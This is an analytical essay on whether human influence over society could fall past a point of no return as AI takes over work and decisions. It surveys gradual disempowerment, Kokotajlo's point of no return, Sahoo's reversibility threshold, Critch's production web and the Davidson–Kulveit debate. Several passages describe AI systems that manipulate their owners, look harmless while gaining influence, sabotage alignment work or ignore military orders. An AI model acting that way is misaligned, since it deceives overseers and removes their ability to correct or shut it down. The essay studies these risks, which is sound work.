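# Is There a Point Below Which Humans Could Not Win Back Control from AI?

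## What a threshold of no return would mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, trade shares, sort job applications and draft advice for officials, and firms and governments keep giving them more of this work. When people also hand over decisions, AI systems gain some of the influence people had over what society does. Researchers disagree about whether people could take that influence back after giving up a large part of it. If people's share of all effective influence fell from 60% to 40% and then to 20%, would it at some point become too small for them to regain what they had lost?

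The percentages are illustrative values of the human share of control, which nobody has measured. This share, written *h*, is the fraction of all effective influence over what society does that people hold, on a scale from 0 to 1. A single number is a simplification, because people can lose control in different ways that need not happen together. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes domination (AI systems hold illegitimate power over people), incapacitation (people lose the capacity to build good lives) and disenfranchisement (humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation). The share *h* captures only disenfranchisement. It also leaves out whose control is at stake and over what, although *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level.

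A minister who approves whatever an AI system drafts, because nobody in the ministry can judge the drafts any more, still has formal authority but has lost most of their effective influence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use a similar scale from 0 to 1 for human agency. In their account, people must be able in practice, through their institutions, to shape the objectives that matter, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, but they do not need to supervise every action. Sienicki and Sienicki do not calibrate the scale or set a universal threshold on it.

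Some measured shares look like *h* but are different quantities. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of US gross domestic product (GDP) for over a century, and consumer spending is fairly stable at around 70%. If the labour share fell to 20%, people might still have considerable influence through what they own and how they vote. A high labour share is also weak evidence that people make the decisions.

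### Getting richer while steering less

Kulveit and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence as AI replaces them in many small steps. They contrast this with the more familiar scenario in which AI systems turn on their makers and take over abruptly. Gradual disempowerment requires no plot or coordinated seizure of power, because it is the combined effect of employers, officials and consumers each choosing whatever works better or costs less.

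The loss comes in two degrees. In the first, relative disempowerment, people keep or even increase their wealth while their part in steering the economy shrinks. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and people command 60 of them. If it then grows tenfold while the human share drops to 20%, people command 200 units out of 1,000. They are more than three times as rich, but their say in the economy has fallen by two thirds. Because incomes rise throughout, few people may see a reason to object.

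In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy around them looks wealthy. This can happen without their nominal income falling. If AI-run firms bid up land, energy and raw materials until necessities cost five times as much, those 200 units buy what 40 bought before, which is less than people had at the start. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a slower route, in which markets stop supplying resource-intensive goods to people because other customers pay more.

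They also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment outside the economy. In culture, their example of relative disempowerment is many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions in some ways have more tools and a wider reach than ever but remain marginal within modern states. In government, the relative case is a country with less crime and better public services whose citizens can no longer change much by voting or protesting. In the absolute case, the state threatens even their basic freedom. In Bales's terms, relative disempowerment is roughly disenfranchisement alone, and absolute disempowerment adds incapacitation.

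### The point of no return

A low *h* does not show that people are unable to raise it again. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that low influence describes a single moment, and that anyone who claims it is permanent must also explain why no realistic means of restoring it remains. People delegate all the time and keep the power to revoke what they delegated. Failure to recover by a particular date would not prove that recovery was impossible, either. Sienicki and Sienicki make this point about collapsed civilisations, and it applies equally to lost influence.

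The question of timing owes much to a short post by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020). Its argument is that anyone planning around an AI takeover should care about the day on which people working to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day may come years before AI systems hold any visible political control. Kokotajlo gives three examples:

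- A developer has a superhuman system that is still confined, nobody knows how to give it safe goals, and rival developers are about to build and release their own. There is no time left to convince them. The actual conquest might take years, but the outcome is already fixed.
- Many weak, narrow AI systems have spread through the economy. They improve faster than the methods for making them safe, and they earn so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow them down or keep them out of positions of power.
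- Tools for persuasion have wrecked public reasoning. AI is not very capable in other respects, but politics has become so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously.

Kokotajlo quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who makes the same point about existential risks in general. Ord says we should look to "the time of action", when someone can still do something, rather than the time of the disaster. With climate change, for instance, the harm arrives long after the emissions that cause it.

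The idea of a point of no return can be extended from risk reducers to any group, as the time after which no action open to that group can restore its lost influence. In the discussion under *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, one reviewer objected that a point of no return exists only relative to a class of interventions, and Kokotajlo replied that the post had tied it to a "we" with some amount of influence to lose. Different groups can therefore reach this point at different times. A trade union may reach it long before a parliament does, and a parliament before the government of a nuclear-armed state. Kokotajlo also allowed that influence might decline over several years, and that the decline might already have begun.

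### Three meanings of "irreversible"

Writers on the subject use "irreversible" for at least three different situations. Suppose a country has handed its whole tax administration to AI systems and now wants human officials back in charge.

Humans may be unable to win back control even if every citizen and official acts together. AI systems might control the payment network and the police, and be able to defeat any attempt to switch them off. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario close to this, in which a state's AI systems can foresee and shut down unrest before it puts any pressure on the government.

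A country might also be capable of restoring human control but fail because its people cannot coordinate. Each region could bring back human officials, but a region that moves alone loses revenue and business to the others, so each waits. People would succeed if enough of them acted together, but too few act because each doubts that the others will. Although this barrier can be very hard to overcome, it can also disappear quickly because it depends partly on what people expect of each other, and those expectations can change in a week.

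In the third situation, recovery is possible and people could agree on it, but nobody is willing to pay for it. For example, the old officials have retired, training new ones would take a decade, and the service would be slower and make more mistakes in the meantime. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, bases a "reversibility threshold" on this situation. Before the threshold, institutions can still find the resources to rebuild human expertise. Beyond it, rebuilding would take such large and sustained investments, in competition with AI systems that already do the job well, that no institution acting rationally would make them. Sahoo grants that an institution could in theory rebuild, but elsewhere describes recovery as infeasible "even if political will exists". The argument from cost does not support this stronger claim, because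 if cost is the only obstacle, enough political will would remove it.

Separating these meanings shows how Kokotajlo's examples differ. In the first and third, the obstacle is coordination, since in one there is no time to persuade rival developers and in the other people can no longer agree on what is true. In the second, the obstacle is mostly cost, since slowing AI down would mean giving up a great deal of money. Recovery becomes strictly impossible only in the first, after somebody has released the system. So a point of no return in Kokotajlo's sense can arrive while humanity as a whole could still recover.

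The threshold also differs among the three meanings. If recovery is impossible for everyone acting together, it is also impossible for people who cannot coordinate or will not make the sacrifices it requires. The practical thresholds would therefore lie at or above the strict one if recovery depended only on *h*. For example, people might stop recovering control at *h* = 0.3 even though recovery remained possible in principle down to 0.05 (both figures are invented). Institutions' refusal to make the necessary sacrifices at some level of *h* is therefore not evidence that recovery is impossible there.

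General accounts of AI risk often combine these meanings. The security professionals' association ASIS International, summarising the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describes regaining control of an AI system as something that can be expensive or even impossible, which combines the third meaning with the first. A report listed among Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* compares existing definitions of "loss of control" from AI and from safety-critical fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Some require only that people can no longer reliably direct or oversee a system, while others emphasise that there is no clear way to regain control.

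### Tipping, blocking and reversing

Much of the argument about thresholds uses terms from the study of complex systems. In a feedback loop, a change sets off effects that either enlarge it (a reinforcing loop) or shrink it (a correcting loop). A tipping point is a level at which reinforcing effects overtake correcting ones, so that the system moves by itself toward a different lasting state. Some systems recover more slowly from small shocks as they approach a tipping point, a pattern researchers call critical slowing down.

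A tipping point need not be a point of no return. In *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026) start by defining a tipping point generically, as a state in which a small change in a system's parameters can significantly change its properties. They treat abruptness and irreversibility as conditions that authors often add. Many systems can tip back, though rarely at the point where they tipped. *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* (2025) uses the standard term, hysteresis, for this difference between the tipping points in each direction. A lake that turns murky at one level of pollution may clear only at a much lower one.

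The same paper distinguishes a tipping point from a threshold, which people tend to confuse. In mathematics, a tipping point is a critical value of the pressure on a system, whereas a threshold is the boundary between the states into which the system may settle. For AI, the pressure might be how cheap AI labour is compared with human labour, and *h* would be part of the state that responds to it. A share of 40% could then be safe under weak pressure and beyond recovery under strong pressure. Sahoo likewise treats the reversibility threshold as movable, depending on how fast AI capability grows, how deeply institutions have delegated, and where in those institutions human capacity is lost.

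Stopping a change and undoing one can also take different amounts of influence. The blocking threshold is the smallest share that can stop a further change, and the reversal threshold is the smallest share that can undo a change already made. If, again as an illustration, these thresholds are 0.3 and 0.5, people can do both at *h* = 0.6. At 0.4 they can refuse the next handover to AI but cannot undo the last one, and at 0.2 they can do neither. Even at 0.4 they may not have passed a point of no return, because a group that can hold its position may later gain influence by other means.

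Blocking works only against changes that somebody has to propose. It doesn't work against drift, in which what a rule or institution achieves changes while its formal text stays the same. If elections go on as before but elected officials rely on AI systems to tell them what to pass, how to word it and what the existing law is, *h* falls without any proposal for people to vote down.

There are three positions on whether a threshold exists. The first is that below some level of *h*, the decline reinforces itself until people reach a state they cannot leave. The second is that people notice and correct the damage while they still have enough influence to do so. The third is that different groups lose and regain different kinds of control at different times, so no single level of *h* is a point of no return.

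Kulveit and colleagues warn of an effectively irreversible loss of human influence but do not say where a threshold would lie. They list the thresholds or tipping points beyond which human influence becomes "critically compromised" among the questions that research has yet to address. They also list the question of how to distinguish AI that extends what people can do from AI that displaces their influence, which any attempt at measurement would have to answer first.

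## The view that decline feeds on itself until it cannot be undone

The case for a threshold starts with why governments and firms serve people. People have some direct control through voting and choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions also serve people because they cannot function without them. A firm needs workers, who can strike or leave. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight in its army. It also needs most people to obey the law willingly, because no police force could compel everyone at once. Nobody set up this dependence as a safeguard, and people rarely notice it because no society has ever had to manage without it.

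If AI systems do the work instead, this protection weakens. Direct control, such as voting, weakens too. A government that ignored an election today would risk strikes, unpaid taxes and mutiny, but these threats work only while the government needs people. According to this argument, humanity could lose control of its future even if AI systems faithfully followed their operators' instructions. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's coauthors, defended the argument on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation.

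None of this implies a threshold yet, because each loss of influence might cause only smaller losses after it. If losing one percentage point of *h* led to the loss of another half point, then a quarter and so on, the total loss would settle at two points. The decline would continue by itself only if each point lost led to at least one more. So people who believe in a threshold need to show that the reinforcing loops exist and are that strong.

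### Money, politics and the state

Suppose firms run largely by AI earn a growing part of a country's income. They spend some of it on lobbying and campaign donations. Lawmakers respond with faster permits for data centres, lower taxes on computing than on wages, and lighter liability for automated decisions. The firms' profits rise again, so they can spend more on lobbying. Trade unions and firms that still employ many people have less to spend on opposing these policies, because their income is shrinking.

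Money has been observed to buy political influence. Kulveit and colleagues use the tobacco industry's influence on politics and culture as an analogy, though EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) notes that they do not present it as a precedent for AI. The rest of the loop is argued rather than observed, and the argument has a gap. AI firms have human owners, so when such a firm lobbies successfully today, influence passes from some people to others and *h* does not change. For *h* to fall, the owners must lose control as well.

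Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, describes how that might happen. Machine learning is good at goals that are easy to measure, such as increasing someone's wealth on paper, and much worse at goals that are hard to measure, such as increasing their effective control over resources. Investors in Christiano's story own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the profits to affect the world, but their advisers eventually manipulate them into thinking they have had an impact. Christiano forecasts this outcome if researchers fail to make AI systems try to do what their operators want. The argument of Kulveit and colleagues does not depend on that failure.

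A second feedback loop involves public finances. A government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep people healthy, educated and in work. Once most revenue comes from AI firms, spending on schools and hospitals brings in little revenue, so the government has less reason to fund them. It also has less to fear when citizens object. People with worse schooling and less economic influence then contribute even less, so the state needs them less. Automating the police and the army removes another check on the government, because human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

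The obvious comparison is with oil-rich states, several of which tax their citizens lightly and are not very accountable to them. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that the effect of new revenue depends a lot on the institutions already in place. No state yet relies mainly on AI revenue, so this loop is an inference from other cases.

Military competition makes this decline harder to reverse. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a modern military without AI would be outmatched, so removing it would endanger a nation's security. Governments would come to rely on automated defence through many small decisions, each saving time or money.

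### Culture and skills

To regain influence, people have to organise, which requires some shared information, some trust in each other and an idea of what they want. AI systems increasingly write and select what people read and watch, and their developers can improve them by trial and error on anything measurable. Christiano argues that a system can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages, but cannot learn that way to help Bob work out whether he should. If persuasion improves faster than judgement, campaigns for reform find it harder to choose the right target. Christiano expects strong populist movements for change, but mostly badly directed ones. Such movements win few rules limiting persuasion, so it keeps improving.

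Public bodies could make this worse without intending to. If ministers judge a police force by the number of complaints, and AI systems help to run it, the force may learn to suppress complaints and hide its failures. The public would then be falsely reassured when it needed accurate information. Duvenaud adds a further step, according to Wiblin's summary of the interview, in which communication between machines increasingly shapes culture and people have less part in it. Companies already tune what people see to hold their attention. Such influence could make people less able to organise against AI, but that is a prediction, and cheap AI tools might equally help them find allies and draft demands.

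Skills can decline before any machine replaces them. A seventeen-year-old who expects AI to read scans better than any radiologist within ten years has little reason to start medical training that takes longer than that. If enough students reason this way, hospitals run short of radiologists and buy AI systems to fill the gap. The students' expectation then helps cause the replacement, even if the systems are worse than the missing doctors would have been, and fewer people remain who are able to notice the difference.

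The evidence for this loop is thin, because it mostly concerns individual tasks. *AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance*, from Carnegie Mellon University, describes an experiment in which people who lost their AI assistant after about ten minutes solved problems at a rate around 20% below a control group's. The experiment does not show how AI affects what teenagers choose to study. EconoTimes reports on an April 2026 study of more than 20 companies by a Massachusetts Institute of Technology working group. Workers spent more time supervising automated systems and less operating processes by hand, but the study found no consistent change in the skills their jobs required.

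### The reversibility threshold

Sahoo's March 2026 paper applies the loss of skill to government, and places the reversibility threshold at the point where too little skill is left. The paper is set around 2049, after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. In this scenario, AGI systems choose and amplify information to hold attention, so governments respond to the most visible crisis and neglect slower dangers. Each crisis uses up emergency funds and analysts. An economist who can forecast a financial collapse leaves because the agency keeps interrupting the work, and an analyst working on prevention moves to emergency response.

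Human deliberation now looks slow and expensive, so agencies delegate more of it. Officials then get less practice at judging difficult questions, which makes further delegation look sensible too. Sahoo calls the remaining human capacity of institutions *C* and the critical level *C̄*. When *C* falls below *C̄*, institutions stop paying to rebuild lost expertise. The AI systems keep pursuing values that people wrote into them decades earlier. Elections and budget votes continue, but nobody in government can revise those values.

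Sahoo turned these mechanisms into linked equations and simulated them. Human capacity fell to the threshold within 15 to 20 years if governments did nothing, and within 25 to 35 years if they gave people ways to contest AI decisions and reserved some attention for problems with large consequences. Sahoo concludes that such measures delay the outcome without preventing it. These figures come only from the simulation, with no real government's record to compare them against. The paper also proposes constitutionally protected budgets for prevention and a class of decisions that officials must deliberate on themselves, so Sahoo does not treat the decline as inevitable.

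*C* is also narrower than *h*. A ministry may lose nearly all its forecasters while voters, courts and owners still have considerable influence over what the country does. Sahoo's threshold could settle the larger question only if those groups needed the ministry's expertise to act.

### Why nobody steps out

Competition is the main reason to doubt that a firm or state that saw these loops at work would decide to keep people in charge. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how AI systems at first write emails and handle administration, then run projects and departments, and later manage supply chains too large for any person to follow. Once some firms operate this way, their rivals need more AI to keep up. A freight company whose manager approves each contract within a day loses business to one whose system answers in a second. Christiano expects the same among states. He thinks some may slow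 down, but they will quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

This argument gives a good explanation of why people stop doing the work, but a weak one of why they stop receiving the benefits. A fully automated firm could be as efficient as any rival and still pay its profits to shareholders, who would spend them as they liked. For people to lose the benefits too, competition would also have to put firms that pay out profits at a disadvantage. It might do so to some extent, because a firm that reinvests everything tends to outgrow one that pays dividends, but the size of the effect would depend on how good the investments are.

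People might also keep a supervisory role that means less each year. In an August 2026 position paper cited by EconoTimes, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that users who must keep approving an AI agent's actions may stop paying attention. So the MIT group's observation that workers moved into supervision does not show whether they still decide anything.

### Shifted burdens

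Societies often use one institution to correct another. For example, when markets leave people poor, voters can have the state tax those who gained. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this can shift the burden of protecting people to an institution that is also becoming less dependent on them.

Suppose that in some country people get 70% of their income from work, and the state gets 60% of its revenue by taxing that work. AI pushes both figures down to 10%. The state then redistributes income by taxing AI firms and paying everyone a universal basic income, a regular sum with no conditions. People may well be richer than before, but most of their income now comes from a government that gets hardly any of its revenue from them and would lose little if they went on strike. They have to rely on votes alone for the influence that votes, wages and taxes used to give them together.

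The burden of protecting humans can then shift again, from politics to culture, because the payments last only as long as enough influential people think humans deserve them. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud imagines that the resources that support one person could instead simulate perhaps millions of virtual beings who seem more sympathetic and morally superior. Supporting a "legacy human" might then look irresponsible.

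Giving people shares in AI firms instead of payments would help, since a government could not stop their income by changing one line of a budget. But it would not remove the difficulty, because somebody would still have to enforce property rights, and owning shares does not protect the investors in Christiano's story from advisers who deceive them.

Sahoo makes a more general version of this argument. Economic power pays for political campaigns, regulation decides which industries are profitable, and culture affects both. Using one system to regulate another fails if the same pressures have already weakened the regulator. This is a serious reason to expect the loops to be stronger in combination, but it is also the step with the least direct evidence. It requires several institutions to decline at once, and in most historical cases one of them was working well enough to help repair the others.

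### People cannot do without AI

Some authors describe a decline and also name a condition after which they think people could not recover. The condition differs from author to author.

Christiano places the point of no return where people could not recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems go wrong together. Training may produce some AI systems that seek influence, because performing well in training helps them gain it. Such systems gain most by being useful and looking harmless while people can still recover from a large failure. Once recovery is impossible, they can gain more by securing influence in the aftermath of a failure than by cooperating with existing institutions. Passing this point therefore makes such a failure more likely.

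Christiano expects the decline to become irreversible during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A society that could survive the failure of its automated systems in an ordinary year might not survive it during such a crisis, so that is when recovery would first become impossible. The crisis also causes the first few systems to fail. The disruption then pushes other systems into conditions unlike those they were trained for, and frightened people make mistakes of their own. There might be little warning, because if engineers are good at fixing small failures, Christiano notes, society may never see a medium-sized one.

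The same loss can happen quietly. In another of Christiano's scenarios, military leaders give an order and find it ignored. They panic and try to respond, but their response has to go through the same automated institutions.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe "irreversible entanglement", where nobody can separate essential infrastructure and markets from AI without risking collapse, and people have lost the skills to take over. They compare it to the power grid, which a country cannot shut off without immense harm. But people depend on power grids almost completely and still decide where the lines go and what electricity costs. Entanglement removes the option of switching AI off, but people lose control only if AI systems, or the institutions that run them, can also ignore every instruction short of shutting down. Even great harm from switching AI off would not by itself make recovery impossible,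 although that distinction stops mattering if the harm is mass starvation.

### AI can do without people

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells several stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or AI system is the cause. In one, companies adopt software that helps managers and then gradually replaces them. Highly automated companies in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade mostly with each other. New manufacturers join them, using robots that can build almost anything given materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. Together the companies form a "production web" that needs no input from companies outside it.

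By the time people agree that the web is harming their long-term interests, its facilities are everywhere and well defended, and people rely on them for basic needs. The web then uses up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

Humans would have no bargaining power over a self-sufficient production web. Strikes and boycotts work because the other side loses something, and the web would lose nothing. Critch therefore argues, in the comments on *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, that humans must maintain power over the economy, and he counts regulatory capture among the means. The term normally describes an industry gaining control of its own regulators, which most people regard as a failure of government.

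Nothing like a production web exists yet. AI systems run on chips, power stations and data centres that people build and repair, and those people depend on millions of others.

### People cannot organise

The remaining condition concerns people's ability to act together, without which they cannot use whatever bargaining power they still have. People lose this ability in Kokotajlo's story of persuasion tools that ruin public debate, and in Kulveit and colleagues' picture of a state that can stop unrest before it starts. *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism* generalizes the idea by comparison with HIV. The virus destroys the immune system, so otherwise minor infections become fatal. Similarly, a society whose planning, trust or coordination breaks down may succumb to a threat it could once have handled.

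Two news reports from October 2026 suggest that some experts already worry about this. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) reports that researchers think the time to prepare for gradual disempowerment is now, and one of them calls it "a civilization-scale problem". Landymore (2026) follows up that report in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*. Landymore's quotes from Kulveit all come from the 2025 paper, but the article also quotes Jay Chooi, who runs a company that evaluates robots in the workplace. Chooi puts gradual disempowerment at the top of a list of worries, and says many people feel powerless because solving it would take the whole of society. That feeling may lead to actual powerlessness if it stops people from trying.

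### The order in which they arrive

None of these sources ties a condition to a value of *h*. People's ability to do without AI depends on their skills and the spare equipment they have kept, AI's ability to do without people depends largely on robots, and people's ability to organise depends on trust and free communication. These factors can change at very different speeds, so the conditions could be met in almost any order.

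People might come to need AI long before AI stops needing them. This seems more likely than the reverse, because a company can hand over its scheduling with software alone, while an industry that runs without people also needs machines that mine, build and repair. The result would be a standoff in which technicians could shut down the data centres by refusing to maintain them, but might cut off their own food supply by doing so. People would keep some bargaining power, and how much would depend on who could hold out longer.

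The reverse is also possible. A largely self-contained industry might grow up in one region while most people elsewhere still farmed, traded and governed without it. These people could no longer bargain with the industry, but they could survive its closure. Laws or force might therefore still work if people acted before the industry was well defended.

If the ability to organise were the first thing people lost, they would still have the means to recover but could not use them together. This failure need not last. But a state that reads every message and predicts every protest could keep people from finding out how many others agree with them, perhaps for long enough that the other conditions are met too.

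Recovery becomes impossible in the strict sense when people need AI, AI does not need people, and neither law nor force can make AI systems obey. If only one of these conditions holds, people still have some leverage. The order of events also affects what counts as the cause of a disaster. In a comment on the same healthtech post, Critch considers a case where people lose control of AI and automated industry later leads to extinction. Critch would call the loss of control the main cause, because nobody could have averted the extinction after that point.

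## The view that people can correct the decline as it happens

If people lose influence over decades, they also have decades to notice and respond. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson (2025) gives this as one of several arguments that the decline is avoidable. Davidson wrote the post as rough notes after spending a couple of days with the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. Kulveit and two co-authors, Duvenaud and David Krueger, replied to it, and the exchange is a good guide to where the two sides differ.

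Much of this view depends on alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems pursue what the people who build or use them want. Davidson thinks that every convincing story of gradual disempowerment either involves misaligned AI or ends with a few people holding extreme power. He can imagine all humans losing control even if researchers solve alignment, but he guesses that this is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. His estimate isn't based on a model or data, and it is only a ratio, so someone who accepted it and put those other dangers at 20% would put this one at 2%.

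In the discussion under the post, Kulveit objected that the answer depends on what "alignment" means. If it means that an AI system does what its developer wants, and settles conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad, he thinks humanity could still lose control to such systems. If it means that AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, he agrees that alignment would remove the danger, but then the definition already includes most of the solution. Davidson answered that even if AI met only the weaker standard, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

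### Time to learn

A coup, or a takeover by AI systems that hide their intentions, may become obvious only when it is too late to resist, and whoever is behind it will fight back. Davidson argues that gradual disempowerment differs in both respects. People would live through its early stages, understand the problem far better than anyone can today, and have more capable AI to help fix it. He concludes that most work on it can wait. He adds that if everyone were heading for absolute disempowerment, they would all have an extremely strong incentive to stop it.

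People lose the means to correct the decline as their motive to do so grows. While incomes are still rising, they have bargaining power but may see nothing to complain about. By the time they can no longer afford food, they have a strong reason to act but probably very little bargaining power left. Correction therefore requires a period in between, when the harm is plain and people still have some bargaining power. That period may not exist, or may be too short to pass a law.

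To correct the decline as it happens, people would also have to understand it. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that in five, ten or twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. If that happened, people would learn rather little from decades of experience.

Time might also help because AI systems can work on alignment. Gradual disempowerment is most distinct from other AI dangers if AI is aligned well enough not to seek power but too poorly to represent people's interests. Davidson doubts that this state would last. Companies could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment for years, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person. Fairly well-aligned systems would make progress and produce better-aligned successors, which would make further progress.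 Badly misaligned systems might sabotage the work, but that is the familiar danger of power-seeking AI rather than one distinct to gradual disempowerment.

Krueger mainly objects that people may not use a solution even if they find one. He expects safe systems to perform much worse than unsafe ones, so that competition stops companies from adopting the safe ones. If the performance gap is smaller than he expects, Davidson's argument is strong.

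### Asking for advice

Leaders who were unsure where things were heading could ask AI advisers. Davidson expects that if researchers solve alignment, presidents and company heads will be able to get truthful advisers of this sort, and will want them. Such an adviser could tell a head of government that within fifteen years the current defence policy would leave nobody in the cabinet able to countermand an order, and suggest changes.

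Duvenaud agreed that truthful advisers might be enough to prevent coordination failures, but asked why political leaders today so regularly appoint bad advisers or listen to them. Davidson partly conceded the point. He finds it more plausible that advisers would give too little warning of a future much worse than it could have been than of one in which everybody dies. Advisers would therefore protect better against absolute disempowerment than against relative disempowerment.

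### Few people to convince

Davidson counts a few dominant countries, chiefly the United States and China, and a few leading AI companies, run by perhaps dozens of people in total. Governments can regulate the companies. The leaders also deal with each other repeatedly, which helps agreements last because the others can later punish anyone who cheats. None of these people wants to lose power. At worst, Davidson suggests, they could sit in bunkers while their AI systems competed fiercely above ground, then take control of whatever the systems had won.

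Davidson also argues that people can own AI firms or tax AI income, and suggests that a state could give everyone a sum that they must by law invest, so that they could live off the returns without new payments each year. Kulveit replies that the state has to enforce both property and taxes, so this approach relies more heavily on the state.

Kulveit also rejects Davidson's picture of a few dozen people in control. He thinks the person nominally in charge of a state or a large company often serves it more than they control it, and that formal power can outlast real power. British officials, for example, collect taxes in the name of a king who has no say in them. Kulveit assumes that a government's AI systems will work for the institution, and that its leaders will end up approving whatever the systems produce. If the systems worked for the president personally, a republic would become a dictatorship,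 and both the state and its citizens would fight that.

Davidson asked why the government's leaders wouldn't see this coming and change the systems' goals. He also asked why AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people. These are good questions, and Kulveit needs to answer them. Part of the answer is that leaders need the consent of many others in the government to change its AI's goals. For example, a minister who wants a slower system with more human review has to persuade the treasury to pay for it, and also persuade colleagues whose departments rely on the fast one.

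Krueger thinks leaders could knowingly give up power to AI. A leader might accept a deal to be rich and powerful for the next hundred years, after which an AI system takes over without constraints. If enough rivals take such deals, those who refuse fall behind and lose power sooner, so even a leader who cares about the distant future feels pressure to accept. Davidson objected that this would require misaligned AI, because otherwise the leader could hand power to a system that represented the leader's interests. Krueger disagreed, saying that "reality can also just be unfriendly to you".

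This is a more serious reply than Kulveit's, because it doesn't require anyone to be deceived or outmanoeuvred. But it needs a reason why an AI that will one day do as it pleases is more competitive than one that stays loyal. If the two are equally capable, a leader gives up nothing by choosing the loyal one. Krueger expects safety to reduce performance a lot, which would be such a reason, so here too the disagreement is about how large that reduction is.

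Even leaders who all want an agreement may not reach one. Krueger notes in the same discussion that cooperation usually produces a gain, with no clearly correct way to split it. For example, two states might both be safer if they limited military AI, but disagree about which limit to adopt. An equal limit on the number of systems favours the state with the better ones, while an equal limit on total capability favours the state that can build more. Each might hold out for the limit that favours it while both armies automate further. Such a dispute only delays correction unless something becomes irreversible in the meantime, so it can't show by itself that a threshold exists.

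### Davidson's case for the other side

Davidson also wrote out the best opposing argument he could find. It starts with about 20 leading AI companies, several competing blocs of countries, and hundreds of firms adapting AI for particular markets. The AI systems don't seek power but are somewhat misaligned, and deploying them brings large competitive advantages.

People then adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. They come to think that an AI system's own projects are a fine use of resources, stop caring about what happens in 20 years, and prefer AI that plays down the risks. Those who see the problem start fewer AI companies, so their share of wealth shrinks, and those who do join in tend to change their beliefs to match. Eventually anyone who wants to compete must use superintelligent systems that return a tiny bit of value and divert more than 99% to their own goals.

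This version has hundreds of leaders. They don't expect to die, and many deny that they are losing anything. They also have trouble checking each other's promises. One country's AI would have to inspect all of another country's AI training data and code for anything faked or hidden to confirm that the other AI will keep an agreement. The second country refuses because the inspecting system might pass on what it learned, and nobody has been able to verify that system either.

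Davidson then tried to make the argument work assuming alignment is solved. In this scenario, AI companies know how to build truthful systems, but customers prefer flattery, and truthful systems make the companies look bad. The companies stop offering them and convince themselves that what they sell is truthful, so their own executives go without honest advice too. The few people who insist on the truth can protect their own wealth, but their wealth may be less than 1% of the world's total, and they would lose any vote on how to use the rest.

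Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, though still not a large threat. AI has to be truthful where customers can check its answers, and that truthfulness may well carry over to questions they can't check. Employees would also have strong reasons to want honest systems for themselves. Davidson doubts that culture would change as much as the first version claims, because radical changes often happen as older generations die, and he expects people to live far longer. Duvenaud answered that old people mostly lose their influence well before death, as they leave work and fall out of touch, and that he and his coauthors expect the same to happen to almost all humans.

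Davidson thinks people who let AI-made entertainment exploit them will visibly do badly and lose status, and that others will copy those who are flourishing. He also expects humans to control what culture gets made, because they will have the money to pay for it. Kulveit objects that this treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely forms them. He also thinks some anonymous social media accounts in India and Pakistan influence Elon Musk's views, though their owners have almost no economic power. Davidson replied that humans will still own the AI systems that produce culture. But ownership offers less protection if the owners compete for attention, because each would have to publish whatever held attention best.

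### Whose control counts

The share *h* adds up the influence of all people, so it doesn't show how that influence is divided among them. Suppose a few thousand owners and officials hold 10% of all influence and all other people hold 50%, which makes *h* 0.6. If the small group's share rises to 55% and everyone else's falls to 5%, *h* is still 0.6. Humanity could still redirect its AI systems or shut them down, but most people could do neither unless the small group agreed.

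Davidson finds the dynamics that Kulveit and colleagues describe much more convincing as an account of this shift, in which owners and officials keep their power while everyone else loses theirs. He considers the outcome similar to a coup's, though less extreme.

There may therefore be one threshold for most people and another for humanity. Most people could lose the ability to win influence back from whoever held it, human or machine, decades before even the most powerful people lost the ability to win it back from AI. Davidson's argument that a few leaders can coordinate easily applies only to the second threshold. For most people it is bad news, because leaders who can agree quickly to restrain AI can also agree to exclude everyone else from power.

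Davidson also estimates only that humanity as a whole will probably keep control, so an individual can infer very little about whether she will have any. He considers extreme concentration of power, among other outcomes, about ten times more likely than the disempowerment of all humans with alignment solved.

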